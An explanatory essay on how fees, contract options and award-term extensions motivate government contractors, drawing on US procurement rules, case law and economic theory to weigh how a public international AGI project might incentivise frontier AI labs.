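# Contract extensions and future business as incentives for contractors, and for AI labs in a public project

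## Fees, contract length and future business as ways to motivate a contractor

Governments often buy work that nobody can fully describe in advance, such as a new satellite, a weapon or a piece of research. To get a contractor to do this work well, they can pay a fee for good performance or offer the prospect of more work, through a longer contract, a renewal or a better chance at the next award. Anyone setting up a public AI project, in which one or more governments hire private companies to build the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, would face the same choice. It is an open question whether the prospect of staying in such a project would discipline an AI lab more than fees would, and most of the relevant research comes from ordinary procurement and economics.

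### The terms of a contract

Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives an agreed sum, keeps any savings and covers any overruns. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer repays the firm's allowable costs (those the purchasing rules accept) and usually adds a fee. Cost reimbursement gives the firm little reason to economise, and the US government has been trying to use less of it. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, made fixed prices with performance-based terms the default for federal agencies. It named research and the early development of major systems as appropriate exceptions.

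The new rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* take the same approach. They reserve cost reimbursement for work whose requirements or costs are too uncertain for a fixed price, and they exempt research and development from the special justification that other cost-reimbursement contracts need. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) explains that agencies apply the rewrite through their own deviations while formal rulemaking continues, so the old and new texts exist side by side for now. Frontier AI development would very likely qualify for cost reimbursement, because its results and costs are hard to predict.

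In an invented example, an agency hires a firm, Northgate, to develop a system that finds hidden cracks in bridges. The agency reimburses the cost of the work, $10 million a year, and pays a fee of at most $800,000 a year. The contract's base period, the time before any extension, is three years.

The fee is what Northgate receives above its reimbursed costs. It may differ from profit in the everyday sense, because a firm may incur costs that the government does not recognise as allowable (Federal Acquisition Regulation, *15.404-4 Profit*, 2026). US law limits a fixed fee to 15% of estimated cost for research and development and 10% for most other work. Northgate receives $300,000 a year as a fixed fee and can earn another $500,000 a year as fee at risk, which the agency can withhold for poor performance.

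Each year an agency official judges the work and decides, without needing the contractor's agreement, how much of the $500,000 to pay. US agencies call this an award fee and use it when the work is too complex or uncertain to set objective targets in advance. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a contractor gets no award fee if its overall performance is below satisfactory, and it cannot earn in a later period any fee it failed to earn in an earlier one.

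After the base period come two options of one year each. An option is an extension that the buyer may take up or not, as it chooses; Ford (2019), in *Common Contracting Options and Considerations*, stresses that the right is the government's alone. Northgate could do brilliant work and still not get a fourth year. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.2* (2026), the official in charge must find, among other things, that:

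- money is available and the agency still needs the work;
- extending the contract is the most advantageous way to meet that need;
- the contractor's performance has been acceptable.

"Acceptable" is a fairly low bar, so an option mostly discourages bad work and does little to reward excellent work. Still, a General Services Administration rule, *517.202 Use of options*, lists better contractor performance and longer relationships with consistently good contractors among the reasons for using options. For services, the base period and options normally total no more than five years, although the subpart setting this limit does not formally cover research and development services.

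An award term is an extension that the contractor earns by meeting stated performance standards. For example, Northgate might earn two more years if its system finds 95% of the flaws that the agency plants in annual trials. *Award Term Incentives*, guidance from the US Federal Acquisition Institute, recommends running award terms separately from options and award fees. It also reports a suggestion from agencies and vendors that award terms may motivate contractors more than fees do, but it gives no measurements to support this.

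After at most seven years, the agency opens the work to rival bidders, a process called recompetition. Northgate can bid again, and its past-performance rating, a recorded score of its earlier work, counts in that competition and in its bids to other agencies. Officials must also consider a firm's evaluations on other contracts before they take up an option, and when they negotiate a fee, they may offer more to a firm that has done similar work well.

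### Revenue and rent

Two extra years would bring Northgate $21.6 million in revenue, but nearly all of it would go on wages, equipment and materials that Northgate would not have to pay for if the work stopped. Comparing the $21.6 million with the $500,000 a year of fee at risk therefore overstates how strong an incentive the extension is.

What Northgate actually stands to lose is its rent. In economics the word has nothing to do with leases: it means what a contractor gains from the work over its next-best use of the same people and capital. With some made-up but plausible figures:

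| Northgate, per year of extension | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.8 million |
| Less reimbursed costs | −$10.0 million |
| Fee, if earned in full | $0.8 million |
| Less costs the agency refuses to reimburse | −$0.1 million |
| Less what the same people and equipment would clear on the next-best job | −$0.5 million |
| Plus side benefits, beyond any the next-best job would bring | +$0.2 million |
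| **Rent** | **$0.4 million** |

Over two years the rent comes to $800,000, under 4% of the revenue. That is more than one year's fee at risk but less than the $1.5 million at risk over the whole base period. The rent also arrives years later, so Northgate will apply a discount factor to it, counting next year's payment as worth less than today's to allow for the chance that the relationship ends first.

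The rent depends on the firm's next-best job, so two firms with identical contracts can have very different incentives to keep them. If Northgate's engineers could clear $900,000 a year elsewhere, the rent would be zero and losing the extension would cost the firm nothing. If they had no other work and nobody else wanted the equipment, the rent would rise to $900,000 a year.

Fees and future business overlap as incentives, because future business is largely a stream of future fees. An agency that pays low fees therefore also makes its contract extensions less valuable to the contractor.

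Side benefits are the main exception. A contract can help a firm attract and keep good staff, learn things it can use in other products, and build a reputation that wins other customers. Some firms value these benefits enough to work for no fee. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026) provides for cost-sharing contracts, in which the contractor takes no fee and bears part of its own costs because it expects "substantial compensating benefits". A buyer cannot reduce such benefits by a tenth after a mediocre year, as it can with a fee. It can withdraw them mainly by ending the work, and even then the firm keeps what it has learned.

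### Promises that no court enforces

Northgate and the agency may rely partly on understandings that are not written in the contract. For example, the firm fixes a problem that the specification missed, and the agency remembers this when it awards the next job. Economists call such an understanding a relational contract. No court enforces it, and each side keeps to it because it values the continuing relationship. It holds only while the gain from cheating once is smaller than the expected loss of future rent.

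Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, traces modern work on the subject to *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, by the Wisconsin law professor Stuart Macaulay. Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and found that businessmen often planned their dealings loosely, rarely took legal action, and telephoned each other when something went wrong. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders for five days in each of four years. In 60% to 75% of them, the firm and its customer had not agreed on terms and conditions or had formed no contract. All ten purchasing agents asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel if they paid the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit.

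They could be casual because other sanctions gave sellers a reason to perform well. Sellers wanted repeat orders and knew that purchasing agents gossiped. Some industrial buyers sent suppliers "report cards", which went to the supplier's top management and could cause trouble for the people responsible for a D or an F. A government's past-performance rating works in much the same way.

These findings may not fully carry over to AI. Macaulay called them tentative and warned of bias in the sample, because all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and 17 made machinery. Most of the goods could pass or fail a test, which left little room for honest disagreement about quality. The safety of a frontier AI system is harder to settle that way. Macaulay also found that firms tended to use detailed contracts when the work was long and complex, or when a default could do great damage, as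 with an airline buying aircraft. Both conditions would apply to an AI project. The contract cases that reached the appeal courts were often brought by dealers who had just lost a manufacturer's franchise and so had no future business left to protect.

### A public AI project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sketches what a public AI project might look like. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone, but "major decisions" would require two thirds of the votes.

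The project would contract development out to one or more companies. MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs (the long computations that produce a model) perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, partly to get well ahead of competitors and partly to make companies want to take part. Member countries would stop frontier training outside the project. MacAskill's draft treaty is slightly less strict. It would let an outside developer train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations if the project approved and the developer accepted checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

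The ban raises a lab's rent by making the next-best use of its researchers less attractive. Access to enormous training runs also raises it, and no ordinary customer could match that benefit. But the project would own the models and all other intellectual property, which lowers the rent. Passing any of that property to a company to sell would be a major decision, so a lab could not count on it.

Choosing which lab to hire would also be a major decision. MacAskill does not say how the project would pay the labs, how long their contracts would run, what would earn a renewal, or what would get a lab dropped. It is also unclear whether dropping a lab would take the same two-thirds vote as hiring one. It would be unfair to make too much of these gaps, since Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as close to work in progress and says Forethought does not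 currently plan to continue this line of research.

MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), outside companies competed for the technical work, while an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. COMSAT lost that role under agreements that took effect in 1973, with a transition lasting until 1979. So an international project can replace a central contractor, though slowly. But COMSAT lost its place in a renegotiation that cut American influence over Intelsat as a whole, so the case provides little evidence about renewal as a reward for good work.

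There are three main views on how a public project should motivate an AI lab. The first is that it should rely on future business, because a lab would lose far more by leaving the project than by forfeiting part of a fee. The second is that it should rely on fees and written terms, because a buyer can withhold money promptly and in proportion to the fault, but may never dare to end the contract. The third is that it should combine them, using fees to reward results it can measure and continued participation to reward quality it can see but could not prove to a court.

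## How an award-term clause lengthens or shortens a contract

A contractor that counts on future business usually has to trust the buyer to remember good work and reward it. An award-term clause puts part of that promise in writing, and some clauses also shorten the contract if the work is poor. The strength of the incentive depends heavily on how the clause is drafted, because a buyer can offer ten years of extra work and still keep the right to withhold all of it.

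### Origin and early use

Air Force officials invented the award term. *The Award Term Incentive* (Edwards, 2002) dates its first use in a government contract to October 1997. Vernon Edwards, who researches and teaches federal contracting, explains that the designers modelled it on the award fee but rewarded contractors with more time on the contract instead of a fee.

In Nextgov's *Use rewards to extend vendors' pacts* (1999), Kelman, who ran the Office of Federal Procurement Policy from 1993 to 1997, credits the idea of award-term contracts to Colonel Darryl Scott, a former director of contracting at Kelly Air Force Base in Texas. One of the base's early award-term contracts, for repairing jet engines, started at seven years, and the contractor's performance could shorten it to as little as five or lengthen it to as much as fifteen. Each year the Air Force gave points for on-time repair,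 affordability, quality and subcontracting to small businesses. It then adjusted the contract's length according to an average over several years, so one bad year had a limited effect but stayed in the average for some time.

Kelman liked the arrangement but thought its standard was too low. A contractor could reach the full fifteen years with work that was merely satisfactory on every measure, and Kelman thought the ordinary payment already covered satisfactory work. Scott told him that the Air Force chose the standard when it was less comfortable with the concept, and that he would probably do it differently now.

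Award-term clauses spread quickly. Edwards searched the federal government's purchasing notices for fiscal 2001 and found 49 planned contracts with an award term. The Air Force planned 12 of them, and the Army and the Navy ten each. Nearly all were for services, from research and development to cleaning and grounds maintenance. The most common design had one base year, four option years and up to five award-term years. The longest contract could run for 20 years, and Edwards worried that such contracts would close parts of the market to competitors.

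These are plans, and Edwards could not confirm that the signed contracts included the award terms. He also missed any purchase whose notice did not use the phrase "award term". He called the incentive unproven and advised professionals to be sceptical of success stories.

### How a contractor earns a year

Edwards reproduces a clause from one Air Force office that works roughly as follows.

1. The clause sets the range. The contract begins at five years and can shrink to three or grow to ten.
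2. An award-term plan lists the criteria on which officials will judge the contractor.
3. Officials give the contractor an interim assessment every six months. When the evaluation period ends, the contractor has seven days to send in its own assessment, of at most ten pages.
4. A review board considers the evidence and makes a recommendation.
5. A "term-determining official" makes the decision. Excellent work adds a year, acceptable work changes nothing, and unacceptable work removes a year.
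6. The Air Force changes the end date, and does not need the contractor's signature to do so.

If the contractor's work is unacceptable in both of the first two years, the Air Force starts looking for a replacement in the third. The award-term feature also stops applying once a year or less remains on the contract, so even excellent work in the final year cannot extend it.

Whether the contract is lengthened or shortened depends mostly on the plan, and many of the plans Edwards read were poor. One Air Force plan for maintaining buildings gave quality a weight of 30%, responsiveness 25%, cost and schedule management 25%, and business relations 20%, but did not define any of these or set a standard for them. An Army plan for engineering support judged the contractor partly on its "ability" to obtain and keep staff, without specifying how well it had to do so. Edwards found this wording in many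 plans and objected that being able to do something is different from having done it.

At the other extreme, a plan for administrative support set standards for 188 criteria. For the equipment inventory, a satisfactory contractor had to count 12.5% of the equipment each quarter with 97% accuracy, and an excellent one had to count 15% with 99% accuracy. Edwards presumed that the agency employed many monitors.

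The vague plans let officials reward quality that they can see but could not prove to a court. But they give the contractor little idea of what will earn the extension, so it has less reason to spend money trying. The 188 criteria are specific, but a firm could satisfy all of them while neglecting whatever the drafters forgot. A public AI project would probably need both hard targets where tests exist and the judgement of qualified people on matters such as how candidly a lab reports problems.

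### What the contractor owns once it has earned a term

An option lets the buyer decide whether to extend a contract, but in Edwards's account, a contractor that has earned a true award term has a contractual right to the extension. The government can avoid the extension only by cancelling for a reason listed in the contract, such as a lack of funds or because the work is no longer needed, or by terminating for convenience. Termination for convenience is the government's general right to end a contract early when doing so suits it, normally with a settlement for the contractor.

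Some agencies use the name but give much less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a standard clause, *Award term incentive* (2008), under which it can cancel or refuse an extension if:

- the contractor missed the performance measures;
- the agency has no funds;
- the agency no longer needs the work;
- the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, has "failed to initiate" the extension, however well the contractor performed.

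The last ground lets an official prevent an extension by doing nothing, which leaves the contractor with something very close to an ordinary option. Edwards uses a separate term, "award option", for an arrangement in which good work earns only another option.

The EPA also owes nothing when it cancels an extension that has not yet begun. It does not treat the cancellation as a termination, so the contractor gets no settlement. NASA's rule, *Award term*, takes the same approach. By contrast, under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a multiyear contract, in which the government buys up to five years of work at once, may entitle a firm to a cancellation charge for start-up costs that it has not yet recovered. NASA hopes that award terms will encourage contractors to invest, but a firm that builds a laboratory because it has earned an extension risks losing the extension.

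These ways of avoiding an extension weaken the incentive even if the government never uses them in bad faith. Northgate, the invented bridge-inspection firm, expected a rent of $800,000 from its two award-term years. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the money or the need will disappear first, the expected rent falls to $600,000. If it also sees a one-in-three chance that the official will not act, the expected rent falls to $400,000. A fee for this year's work carries much less of this risk, because the agency has usually set the money aside and will decide soon.

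### The EPA's rating formula

The EPA's award-term rules, published in the Federal Register's *Acquisition Regulation* (2008), set a higher standard than the one Kelman had criticised. In their example, a contractor does acceptable work if it delivers 75% of its reports within five days, but it must deliver 85% on time to be eligible for an extension.

The companion clause, *Award term incentive plan* (2008), offers two ways of scoring. In the basic version, the contractor must meet every quality level that the plan sets for the evaluation period, and missing any one of them forfeits the extension tied to that period. The alternative uses ratings. Each year officials rate the contractor on product or service quality, cost control, timeliness and business relations. The average of these is the year's score, and the average of the yearly scores determines the reward:

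- 4.6 to 5.0 earns two extensions;
- 4.0 to 4.6 earns one;
- a single rating below 3 earns none, whatever the average.

In the EPA's example, ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 5 give a first-year score of 4.5. Scores of 4.75 in each of the next two years bring the overall average to about 4.67, which earns the contractor two extensions. The other rows below apply the same formula to invented contractors.

| Contractor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average | Extensions |
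|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EPA's example | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.67 | Two |
| All 4s throughout | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | One |
| Perfect for two years, then all 4s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.67 | Two |
| Perfect for two years, then all 3s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.33 | One |
| Perfect except for one rating of 2 in year 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.25 | 4.75 | None |

The steps create some odd incentives. After two perfect years, a contractor can score all 4s in the third and lose nothing. A contractor with all 4s in its first two years cannot reach 4.6 even with a perfect third year, so it has no contractual reason to do better than all 4s again. The clause also has a small drafting error, because an average of exactly 4.6 falls in both bands.

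The floor of 3 is a better feature, especially for dangerous work. It stops a contractor from making up for a serious failure in one area with excellent results in the others. None of the EPA's four standard ratings is for safety, so an AI project that copied the formula would need to add one. Otherwise a lab could score highly on speed and cost control while a safety problem was hidden in its quality score.

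The ratings come from the database where the EPA records contractor evaluations, so a poor rating can also hurt the firm's later bids.

The order of good and bad periods matters too. Under the EPA's rules, a contractor that misses one extension keeps any earlier ones but loses all later ones. Suppose the first 18 months decide one extension and the next 18 months decide another. A firm that does well only in the first period keeps one extension, while a firm that does well only in the second appears to get neither. The clause therefore gives a firm no reason to improve after a bad start.

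### Changing the plan and turning down an extension

The EPA can change the award-term plan without the contractor's consent, though it must consult the contractor first. The US Department of Education's rule, *Award-term contracting*, requires both sides to agree to any change.

If the buyer can make the criteria stricter on its own, the contractor has less reason to invest in meeting them. If the contractor can veto changes, the buyer may be stuck with criteria that no longer measure what it cares about. The second problem looks worse for frontier AI, since a safety test written at the start of a five-year contract could be useless by the second year. The Air Force clause offers a sensible compromise in which the government can change the plan alone before an evaluation period begins, but needs the contractor's agreement to change the criteria for a period already under way.

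The Department of Education also lets a contractor decline an extension, but a contractor that declines one cannot earn any more extensions. The EPA's clause does not give contractors this right. Another agency's clause, which Edwards quotes, allowed a contractor to refuse a three-year extension if it gave a year's notice.

A right to refuse an extension protects a firm whose costs have risen or whose staff could do more valuable work elsewhere. But it means the buyer cannot rely on keeping a good contractor. An AI lab with better commercial prospects might turn down the extension just when the project most needed it.

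### Brookhaven's clause

A contractor runs Brookhaven National Laboratory, a research centre, for the US Department of Energy. Its contract is closer to one for an AI project than most of the contracts in Edwards's survey are, because the contractor manages a large scientific institution and much of the output is hard to specify in advance.

Under Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.2*, the contractor starts with a base period of five years. Each year it can earn another twelve months, up to fifteen extra years. For the first evaluation period, which ended in September 2015, it needed scores of at least 3.1 for both science and technology and management and operations. The later requirements are stricter:

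| | Overall score needed | Minimum on each individual goal |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Management and operations | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Good science cannot make up for poor management, nor can a strong average make up for a very weak result on one goal. The contractor must also meet any other requirements in the department's evaluation plan, which the department can change without the contractor's agreement before an evaluation period starts.

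A contractor that succeeds every year always has about five years left on its contract, because it earns another year as each one passes. This security probably helps it recruit scientists and plan long projects. The arrangement also delays the penalty for a bad year by about five years. If Northgate had such a contract and discounted future money at 10% a year, losing an extension with a rent of $400,000 would be equivalent to losing roughly $250,000 today.

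A contractor that fails to earn an extension three times can never earn another, so the pressure on it rises sharply after two failures. Suppose it has earned two extensions and missed two in its first four years. It could still earn thirteen more, so it might lose thirteen years of work if it misses a third time.

After a significant failure of management controls, or a performance failure of the most serious class, the department can also take away up to three years that the contractor has already earned. A contractor with five years left could then have two. This part of the clause is the most relevant to AI safety, because a grave security breach or a concealed accident would call for a quicker response than the loss of one year far in the future.

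Even so, replacing the operator of a national laboratory is hard. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government often has limited ability to create competition for such contracts. Officials must review each one at least every five years and consider, among other things, whether qualified organisations are likely to bid and how a change would affect safety and national defence. The department has, though, let a contractor go in this way at another laboratory, Los Alamos.

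### When bad years take time away

Several agencies in Edwards's survey planned to shorten contracts as well as lengthen them. A clause from the Department of Health and Human Services let a contractor earn up to three extra years, but poor performance could cut the contract to as little as one. Edwards thought that the Air Force and Health and Human Services clauses both dealt badly with inconsistent contractors. He showed the problem by running the Air Force clause through five years:

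| Year | Performance | Change | Total contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | +1 year | 6 years |
| 2 | Excellent | +1 year | 7 years |
| 3 | Unacceptable | −1 year | 6 years |
| 4 | Excellent | +1 year | 7 years |
| 5 | Unacceptable | −1 year | 6 years |

The contractor performs unacceptably in its fifth year but still gets a sixth as a reward for earlier work. The clause bars a contractor from recovering lost time through later excellence, but Edwards evidently takes this to mean that the contractor can still earn new years.

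His remedy is to let the government cancel all the extensions, at no cost, when performance is inconsistent. NASA's rule comes close to this. If a contractor earns an extension and then fails to earn one in any later year, the contracting officer may cancel every earned extension that has not yet begun. NASA requires better than acceptable work for an extension, so a merely acceptable year can put the earlier ones at risk.

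The power to cancel years already earned makes performance in later years count for more. In the third year of Edwards's sequence, the Air Force clause gives the contractor an eight-year contract for excellent work and a six-year contract for unacceptable work, a difference of two years. With NASA's power to cancel, the difference would be three years, because a failure could cancel both of the years already earned. For Northgate, at $400,000 of rent a year, the amount at stake would rise from $800,000 to $1.2 million.

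But NASA's version has a weakness in the last year. Officials usually judge a year after it has ended, and the EPA allows itself up to 120 days to announce the result. With a similar delay, the sixth year in the example would start before anyone had formally judged the fifth, and NASA can cancel only extensions that have not begun. A buyer could avoid this by evaluating the final year early or by leaving a gap between earning an extension and starting it.

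A power to cancel everything also makes each earned year less secure. The contractor will value an extension less if one mediocre year can erase it, particularly if it distrusts the official who decides. Brookhaven's approach seems better to me in this respect, 

because an ordinary miss leaves the earned years alone and only a grave failure puts them at risk.

### Pricing work many years ahead

Edwards called pricing the most daunting part of an award term. US law generally requires agencies to award contracts through competition, and an extension that nobody priced in the original competition looks like a new contract awarded without competition. NASA and the Department of Education therefore require officials to price and evaluate the possible extensions when they first choose the contractor, so bidders have to name prices for work that may be six or ten years away.

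Adjusting prices by a formula tied to an agreed index causes no legal difficulty, but renegotiating them might, because the government's audit office had already objected when agencies renegotiated option prices. One agency in Edwards's survey required both sides to sign an agreement at least eight months before each extension, accepting the original prices. It allowed only changes the law required, and either side could refuse to sign. Edwards thought this arrangement showed a lack of imagination. It also removed most of the advantage of an award term, because a contractor that had earned its extension could still lose it if the agency did not sign.

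Frontier AI would be especially hard to price. The Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids ordinary options when market prices are likely to change significantly, although this rule does not automatically cover research and development. Computing costs and AI researchers' pay would probably count as unpredictable. Cost reimbursement eases the problem because the two sides need to fix only the fee in advance, but it leaves the buyer with the risk of rising costs.

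### Challenging a decision

The Health and Human Services clause barred contractors from taking award-term decisions to a board of contract appeals or a court. Edwards thought that a federal appeals court had almost certainly made this ban worthless in 1997, when it decided Burnside-Ott, a case about a contractor's claim that the government had improperly withheld its award fees.

A later case dealt directly with an award term. CI2, an Atlanta company, supplied staff who registered people for access to US Army bases in Europe. Its contract had a base year, one option year and up to three one-year award terms. The Army's plan described award-term decisions as unilateral and solely at the government's discretion. CI2 performed well enough to earn the first two terms, but in December 2004 the Army wrote that it would not grant the extension and gave no reason.

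In March 2014, Administrative Judge Delman ruled in *Appeals of CI2, Inc* that the Army had abused its discretion and broken the contract. The Army had never set up the review board, and the wrong official had made the decision. The contracting officer testified that CI2's price was about $346,000 above his estimate for the year, but no document from the time supported this, and the Army had twice found the company's prices reasonable.

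So an award term can have legal force even when the buyer claims complete discretion. CI2 had claimed about $1.8 million for two lost terms, but Delman allowed damages only for the first, because nothing showed that the Army would still have needed or funded the work in the second. The ruling came more than nine years after the Army's letter and left the two sides to negotiate the amount. The Army's worst mistakes were procedural, so an agency that convened its board, used the right official and recorded its reasons would be much harder to challenge.

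An award term therefore gives a contractor more security than an unwritten understanding but less than a fee it has already earned. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the buyer a reason to keep good records, but it may also make officials reluctant to refuse an extension based on a judgement they cannot document.

### Award terms in the rewritten regulation

When Edwards wrote in 2002, no regulation governed award terms. Several agencies have since written their own rules, but the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation still has almost nothing on them. Its rules on incentive contracts deal with fees and prices, and the phrase "award terms" appears only in a provision about how long certain ordering agreements last. Agencies may still use award terms, because the regulation permits contract types it does not describe, as long as no law or rule forbids them.

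The regulation requires agencies to collect data on whether award and incentive fees improve performance, but does not require this for award terms. This could be one reason evidence on award terms is so scarce.

The rewrite also makes long contracts possible without award terms. Smith and Burkhart (2025), in *FAR Overhaul Series*, explain that officials can now add option years beyond the fifth unless their agency's own rules prohibit it. NASA's award-term rule still refers to a five-year limit. Where no such limit applies, an official who wants a ten-year relationship can use successive options and keep full discretion over each one. This is convenient for the buyer but gives the contractor a weaker promise than an award term does.

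These rules are still changing. The US Defense Department told its contracting officers to use the rewritten rules on contract types from 16 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers formal proposals for the rules on contract types and on options. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) dates the proposals to 18 September and reports that the public had 31 days to comment.

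A public AI project that hired several labs at once could use another tool from the rewrite, an "off-ramp" for removing underperforming firms from a contract under which several firms compete for orders. Removal can take effect after as little as 15 days' notice, whereas a missed extension at Brookhaven takes about five years to affect the contractor.

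## The case that future business disciplines a contractor more than fees

Award-term clauses date only from the 1990s, but researchers who studied American weapons makers already believed in the 1960s that contractors care more about their next contract than about this year's fee. Economists later worked out when this should be true. The strongest form of the argument is that a contractor usually has much more to gain or lose from the relationship than from any single fee, and that a buyer can use future business to reward good work that no fee formula could describe.

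### Weapons makers and the next programme

The economist F. M. Scherer made an early version of the argument in his 1964 book *The Weapons Acquisition Process: Economic Incentives*. The US Defense Department was then trying to control costs with contracts that let a firm keep a share of whatever it saved. Scherer doubted that this incentive was strong enough, because cutting costs could hurt a firm's chances of winning later work, a loss he called a "user cost". If a firm laid off idle engineers, for example, it would earn a little more now but have fewer people to offer when the next aircraft programme came up.

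Suppose Northgate, the invented bridge-inspection firm, could save $1 million by dismissing five engineers and keep 20% of the saving, or $200,000. If the dismissals cut its chance of winning a later job with a rent of $3 million by ten percentage points, Northgate would expect to lose $300,000 in rent. That is more than it would gain, so it would keep the engineers and the agency would go on paying for them.

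Future business can easily outweigh a fee, but it can also lead a contractor to do things the buyer doesn't want. It encourages good work only if the buyer awards later contracts partly on the quality of earlier work. Scherer wanted the government to evaluate contractors' completed work and attach consequences to the results.

In the 1970s Raymond Hunt, a management professor at the State University of New York at Buffalo, wrote about "extra-contractual influences" on contractors, which are motives outside the written contract such as growth, reputation and the hope of follow-on work. Hunt, Rubin and Perry, in *Federal Procurement*, surveyed 27 companies, including four of the Defense Department's five largest contractors and three of NASA's. Twenty of the companies did more than 80% of their business with the government.

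Companies like these had good reason to keep the government happy because they had little other business. The prospect of future government business might matter much less to a company with millions of private customers. Hunt and colleagues advised caution in generalising from the sample and used the questionnaire mainly to develop hypotheses.

Hunt (1980), in *Use of the Award Fee in Air Force System and Subsystem Acquisition*, later studied 15 award-fee contracts and interviewed a small group of experienced contractor staff. Senior managers at the contractors seemed to treat the Air Force's evaluations as report cards on both the programme and the people running it. Some staff described "evaluation anxiety". Yet the companies rarely passed the award fees on as cash bonuses, even to the programme manager.

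The grade therefore seems to have mattered to people who got none of the fee. A buyer might plausibly get much of the same effect by attaching the grade to later contracts instead of to a fee, but the interviews cannot separate the effect of the grade from the effect of the money behind it. Hunt also favoured award fees, largely as a way for government managers to stay involved in the work.

The US Federal Acquisition Institute (FAI) also suggests that award terms may motivate contractors more than fees do. It adds that the prospect of an extension can encourage a contractor to invest and can attract more bidders. But it says award terms mostly suit services with objective performance measures, and it warns against relying too heavily on subjective ones. Economic theory suggests almost the opposite, that future business has its greatest advantage over fees where objective measures are lacking.

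### Good work that a formula misses

Some aspects of quality are unverifiable, meaning that a buyer can see them but could not prove them to a court. Cesi, Iozzi and Valentini (2009), in *Regulating unverifiable quality by fixed-price contracts*, give the examples of a utility's courtesy to its customers and the noise on a telephone call. In an AI project, unverifiable quality might include how hard a lab's testers try to make a model misbehave.

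A formal contract has to describe the result in advance, in terms that an outsider can check later. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that the two sides can instead base a relational contract on things that only they can see, or that would have cost too much to specify beforehand. Even with a 1,700-page contract, General Motors and its main union still relied on informal agreements to cover important matters.

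Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, gives an example in which a buyer can't solve the problem by paying for something measurable that tends to go with good work. A worker can do nothing or choose one of three projects. The manager sees the choice, but a court can see only whether a certain signal appears, such as a passed test.

| Worker's choice | Cost to worker | Revenue to manager | Joint gain | Chance of the signal |
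|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Project A | 11 | 19 | 8 | 50% |
| Project B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 25% |
| Project C | 22 | 28 | 6 | 100% |

Project A is best for the two parties together, but no bonus for the signal will make the worker choose it. With a bonus below 4, the worker does nothing. Between 4 and 28, the worker prefers the cheap Project B, and above 28, Project C, which produces the signal every time. The worker would prefer A to B only with a bonus of at least 40, and A to C only with a bonus of at most 22.

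Future business solves this. Suppose the manager pays the worker 16 at the start of each period and hires the worker again only after seeing Project A completed. Project A costs the worker 11, leaving a profit of 5 a period. A worker who took the money and did nothing would save 11 once but lose 5 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later profits are worth 45 today, so the worker does Project A. The arrangement fails if the discount factor falls below about 0.69.

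For an AI lab, the signal could be a published safety benchmark. A lab that earned a large fee for its score might train the model to do well on the benchmark, while a lab offered a smaller fee might make only a token gesture. The project's own experts might easily see that neither was what they wanted.

An award fee needs no formula, because the buyer's officials judge the work, so the contrast between future business and fees is less sharp than the theory first suggests. But the buyer saves money whenever it calls the work poor, which gives it a reason to call good work poor. The contractor knows this, so it may not make much effort to earn the fee.

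Ending the relationship does not tempt the buyer in the same way, because the buyer also loses a useful contractor. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that when performance is a matter of opinion, the best arrangement two parties can sustain without a court has only two levels of pay and ends the relationship after poor performance. On this account, a discretionary fee is also partly a relational contract. The contractor trusts the official to judge fairly mainly because the agency will want to work with the contractor, or similar firms, again.

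In practice, American officials seem more inclined to pay contractors too much than too little. According to Government Executive's *Payouts to NASA contractors questioned* (2007), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that NASA's award fees averaged 90% of the maximum. NASA sometimes paid these fees to companies that had missed their schedule and cost targets. NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, later identified $69.7 million in questioned costs and incorrect payments on award-fee contracts.

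These findings weaken the case for fees, because a contractor has little to fear from an official who nearly always pays. They also complicate the case for future business, because an official who is reluctant to withhold part of a fee may be even less willing to end a contract.

### Something to lose

The threat of losing future business works only on a contractor that would be worse off without it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed how much this matters by assuming ideal conditions for reputation. In their model, customers cannot check quality before they buy, but they tell each other everything afterwards, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all.

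Even when customers have good information, a firm that charges only the ordinary competitive price will always cheat. That price just covers its costs, including what its people and equipment could earn elsewhere, so the firm loses nothing when customers leave. Customers know this, so they refuse to pay for high quality.

Customers can give a firm a reason not to cheat by paying more than the competitive price. The firm then earns extra profit on each year's sales and behaves well to keep it. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". At an interest rate of 5%, the firm stays honest as long as a single year of cheating would earn less than 21 times the profit of an honest year.

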